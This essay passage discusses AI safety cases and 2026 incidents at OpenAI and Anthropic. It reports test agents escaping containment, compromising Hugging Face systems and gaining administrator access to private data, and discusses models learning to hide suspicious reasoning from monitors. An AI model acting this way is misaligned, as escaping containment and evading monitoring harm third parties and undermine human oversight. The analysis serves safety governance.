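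Even 95% confidence in a safety argument is modest when the potential harm is severe. Buhl and colleagues proposed an objective of less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing 1,000 or more deaths. If the argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, meeting that objective would require the yearly chance of such an event, given a flaw, to be below two in a million. Nobody has a basis for estimating a probability like that. Barrett and colleagues note that the requirement might ease if several diverse arguments supported one claim, or if the developer made a weaker claim, such as that losses above a stated amount have at most a stated probability. They leave open whether any practical method could reach the confidence that catastrophic harms require.

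The basic probabilities came from a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately and revise them after seeing each other's reasons. This version used language models instead of experts, which makes the procedure easier to repeat and its reasoning easier to inspect. However, repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on much the same text may share mistakes.

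The more useful part of the method may be how it handles doubts, called defeaters. Somebody records each doubt, such as "the testers used worse tools than an attacker would have", beside the claim it threatens. The developer must then refute it, change the system or the argument, or accept a residual risk. Developers decide which doubts to investigate first based on how much each would reduce confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to settle. Barrett and colleagues want the process to include outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

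If a model turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, assessors could use the list to find the claims that had lost their support, just as they would use the indicators for self-driving cars. Like those indicators, the list covers only doubts that somebody has thought of.

### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the practice behind it. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Published AI safety cases mostly justify a decision to release a finished model. In effect, the developer argues that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers also test engines, for example by firing birds at them, but Feakins and colleagues point out that the test is only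 one part of the argument, and that people trust the engine because of decisions made throughout its design.

They want AI developers to identify hazards before training and change the training if necessary, for example to limit what a model learns about weapons. They object to separate safety cases for separate stages, since decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. They also warn of "paper safety", in which people fill in a safety case like a form to confirm what they have already decided.

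The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that safety cases have bad effects on how people think, and says developers should collect evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risks throughout development is what a safety case is for. Their reply answers his complaint if companies use safety cases the way engineers do, but it doesn't show that they will, especially when the people who write the case want to release the model.

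The comparison with engines is also limited, because an engineer can calculate what a thicker blade will do before making one, while AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. They therefore can't design out every dangerous ability in advance. This makes early work on hazards harder, but it also makes waiting until release riskier, because a model can do damage inside the company as soon as it has a dangerous ability.

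### Astra and the Critical level

In 2026 OpenAI had to revise its claims about both ability and containment. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

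On 1 September, after gathering more evidence, OpenAI declared that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on a public test, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material before, so its staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks that used them.

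The inability argument rested on the premise that the model lacked the ability. Under Buhl and colleagues' rule that a system counts as unsafe until the case shows otherwise, that argument failed on 7 August, not on 1 September, because "We cannot rule it out" already means that nobody can make it. OpenAI acted on that reading by pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Waiting for proof would have delayed the pause by 25 days.

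OpenAI found the problem before release, as the framework is meant to ensure. But the framework also requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and some of the work on Astra did not meet the new requirements when the company realised that it might have to meet them. A model gains an ability during training before anybody can measure it, so a rule that applies only once a test has found the ability takes effect late. The delay is longer if the tests are infrequent or too easy.

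### The agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several models in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes how the models got out and compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. An internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible, and Astra was not involved.

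The failed premise here was that the environment would contain the models. Because the models were running with reduced safeguards, the safety of the tests depended heavily on that premise. Testers have a reason to reduce safeguards, since a model that refuses a task doesn't show whether it could do it. But a more capable model needs stronger containment, and testers have to choose the containment before the tests show how capable the model is.

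OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was already using for released models and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. If so, the safety case for released models still stood, but it didn't cover tests run without those safeguards. A failed premise casts doubt on other claims that share it, so the breach cast most doubt on other work that relied on the same isolation, including training.

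A second premise was about which activities most needed monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains that the company had focused on internal use of its best models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. That judgment of where the danger lay was a safety prediction, and the July tests were a strong reason to doubt it.

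According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the suspicious activity to the agents. Those on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. That may have been reasonable given what they had seen, since nothing serious seems to have happened yet. But like the managers who saw the first eroded O-rings, they had evidence that something was behaving in a way the design did not allow, and no rule required them to stop until they understood why.

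Anthropic's cybersecurity tests also failed, for a simpler reason. An outside testing partner left internet access on, although the instructions required it to be off, and four Anthropic models reached outside systems, according to a Hindustan Times (2026) report on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. In one incident, a model gained administrator access to another party's system and saw a person's private data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight.

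The two companies' failures have different remedies. Anthropic assumed that somebody had followed an instruction, which a second person can check in minutes. OpenAI assumed that its barriers were stronger than its models, which no checklist can establish.

### Pauses and new requirements

Right after the July breach, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It examined each kind of work before letting it resume. By 18 August it had also put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, by which time it had put new safety and security requirements in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

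The containment premise then failed again. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that on 20 September OpenAI's monitors found that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. This second failure came after weeks of work to strengthen the barriers, so it is better evidence about the repairs than about the original barriers. However, the monitoring had improved, since it caught the model and led the company to stop.

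During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of ability, making the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. The guidelines also ask developers to keep records of agents' activity that nobody, including the agents, can alter. They cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express notes, not internal use or public release.

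OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, fills in some of what was missing. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. By then OpenAI had changed its containment argument, concluding that isolated environments alone could not hold highly capable models. It did not claim that its own environments were impossible to breach, and it now relies on isolation, monitoring and the model's own behaviour together.

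This is close to what Feakins and colleagues asked for, because safety arguments now start during training, but it keeps the separate stages they objected to. If a review before employee use found a problem that began in the research stage, the company would need to return to that stage, but a company under pressure to release a model may prefer to add another safeguard at the end.

Anthropic delayed a model at an even earlier stage. It disclosed in its share filing that it had put off pre-training, in which a new model learns from a very large body of text, for more than a month. It wanted to better protect its intellectual property and the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Infocom reported on 1 December that Anthropic had also described a six-week delay in pre-training new frontier models as independent of any security incidents. This may be the same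 delay. If so, Anthropic revised its plans because it foresaw a weakness, whereas OpenAI revised its plans after its barriers had failed.

Pauses are costly, and Anthropic warned investors that pausing could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. A pause is therefore some evidence that a company takes a problem seriously, but not that it has solved the problem. To judge that, an assessor would need to know what changed before work resumed and how the change was tested.

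The risk levels assigned to AI models also keep changing. EconoTimes reported in November that OpenAI had placed GPT-6.2 Astra in its High tier for AI self-improvement, and that both that model and GPT-6.2 Sol were at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The Sol line had been at High in August. A company that relies on arguments that its models are unable to cause harm has to replace those arguments separately for each danger, and it can't assume that safeguards built for one danger will work for another.

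### Duties to update a safety argument

Companies and governments have also begun to set rules for when a developer must revise its safety argument. Some rules require reviews on a schedule, and others require them after certain events.

| Arrangement | When a new assessment is due | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice: model reports | Check at least every six months, and revise if new abilities or uses raise the risk | A code that companies sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act |
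| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Every three to six months | The company's own policy |
| Illinois's audits | Every year from 2028 | State law |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | Before a model moves to employees or to the public | The company's own policy |
| OpenAI leaders' proposal | Before a model passes an agreed limit on ability | Nothing yet |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in the EU and California. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it covers foreseeable risks that a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The EU Code requires companies to report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. This may be the Code's most useful requirement, because companies must choose those conditions before they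 have a result they might want to explain away.

A yearly audit would be a poor way to learn that an inability argument had failed, because models change too quickly. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the cyber tasks that models can complete would become almost six times longer between one audit and the next. Astra's rating changed within a month. A yearly audit can still show whether a company follows its own procedures, because those change more slowly than models, and an outsider may notice a bad habit that staff have stopped seeing.

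In the newest proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

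Such a rule needs a measure of ability that works before the model is finished and means the same thing at every company. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 4 and the correct word after that 1 in 16, its perplexity over the two words is √(4 × 16), or 8. Its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among eight equally likely words.

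Measuring perplexity takes little compute, so developers could track it throughout training and see that a model was nearing a limit before the model crossed it. But Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could use such techniques to make a model much more capable without moving it closer to the limit, so a perplexity limit relies on the inability argument's third premise, that later changes add little. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

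Altman and Brockman don't settle who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. Without an answer, the proposal has the same weakness as EcoHealth's tenfold limit on virus growth, which relied on the party that wanted to continue to recognise when it had to stop.

### Who decides that a claim has failed

Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for releasing products, can approve or reject its advice. NASA's Marshall centre had a similar arrangement, in which the manager who had to get the boosters ready could also waive the constraint on launching them. OpenAI has a further check, because a committee of its board oversees the leaders' decisions.

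OpenAI has reversed the burden of proof for urgent decisions. In June, staff could let an evaluation continue after an alert unless they saw a reason to stop. Since August, if the monitors find that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the teams on call have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This is a clear improvement, because uncertainty now leads to a stop, but it will also cause more unnecessary stops. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

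ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first external assessors to work inside OpenAI. TheZvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo will test: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Together, these claims form an argument that the models are trustworthy, with monitoring as a second line of defence. An assessor can find one claim false without judging the whole model.

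The assessors have less access than Altman promised in September, when he spoke of access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but it can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined.

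An outsider would learn about an alert like the one on 27 June from messages and informal conversations. Test results and model weights would not show that somebody had seen a warning and decided to carry on. An assessor who publishes a finding months later also has much less influence on a training run than the NRC had on North Anna, which it could keep shut until the operator proved its case.

Courts may also judge safety claims, though only after a failure. In November California sued OpenAI over what the state says were at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped test environments, and asked a court to order safeguards. If that count is right, the assumption that test environments contain agents had been failing regularly, and the Hugging Face incident was the most visible case. These are allegations, and the count would exaggerate the danger if it mixes trivial cases with serious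 ones.

### Whether harm would show in time

The 2026 incidents give some idea of how long people have to act once a premise has failed. OpenAI had weeks between the first alert and the breach of Hugging Face. The sessions in which Anthropic's models reached outside systems lasted 10 to 34 hours. Both companies would have had time to stop if someone had been watching and had known to do so.

OpenAI's August procedure sets a target of 30 minutes for an alert after its monitors detect suspicious activity, then allows up to 30 minutes for a decision. By November the company had added an automatic pause for any research model that reaches the internet, and a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt instruction. The weakest part is now the time before detection, because a 35-second stop doesn't help when the monitors misclassify activity as ordinary work.

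Problems may become harder to notice. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, and OpenAI has found that its models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. As a precaution, its guidelines call for hiding this reasoning from the automated graders that score models in training. If graders could penalise a suspicious thought, models might learn to leave it out of what they write and act on it anyway. The monitors would then report fewer problems, and staff could mistake this for better behaviour.

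After release, the developer may never see the harm. Someone who uses a model to find a flaw in a company's software has no reason to report it, and the victim may take months to notice. Logs can reveal misuse on the developer's own service, but not on a stolen copy of the weights, which thieves could run without monitoring and the developer could not shut down. As with the Trinity test, the safety argument has to come first, before the developer trains a model worth stealing. Anthropic chose to delay at that point.
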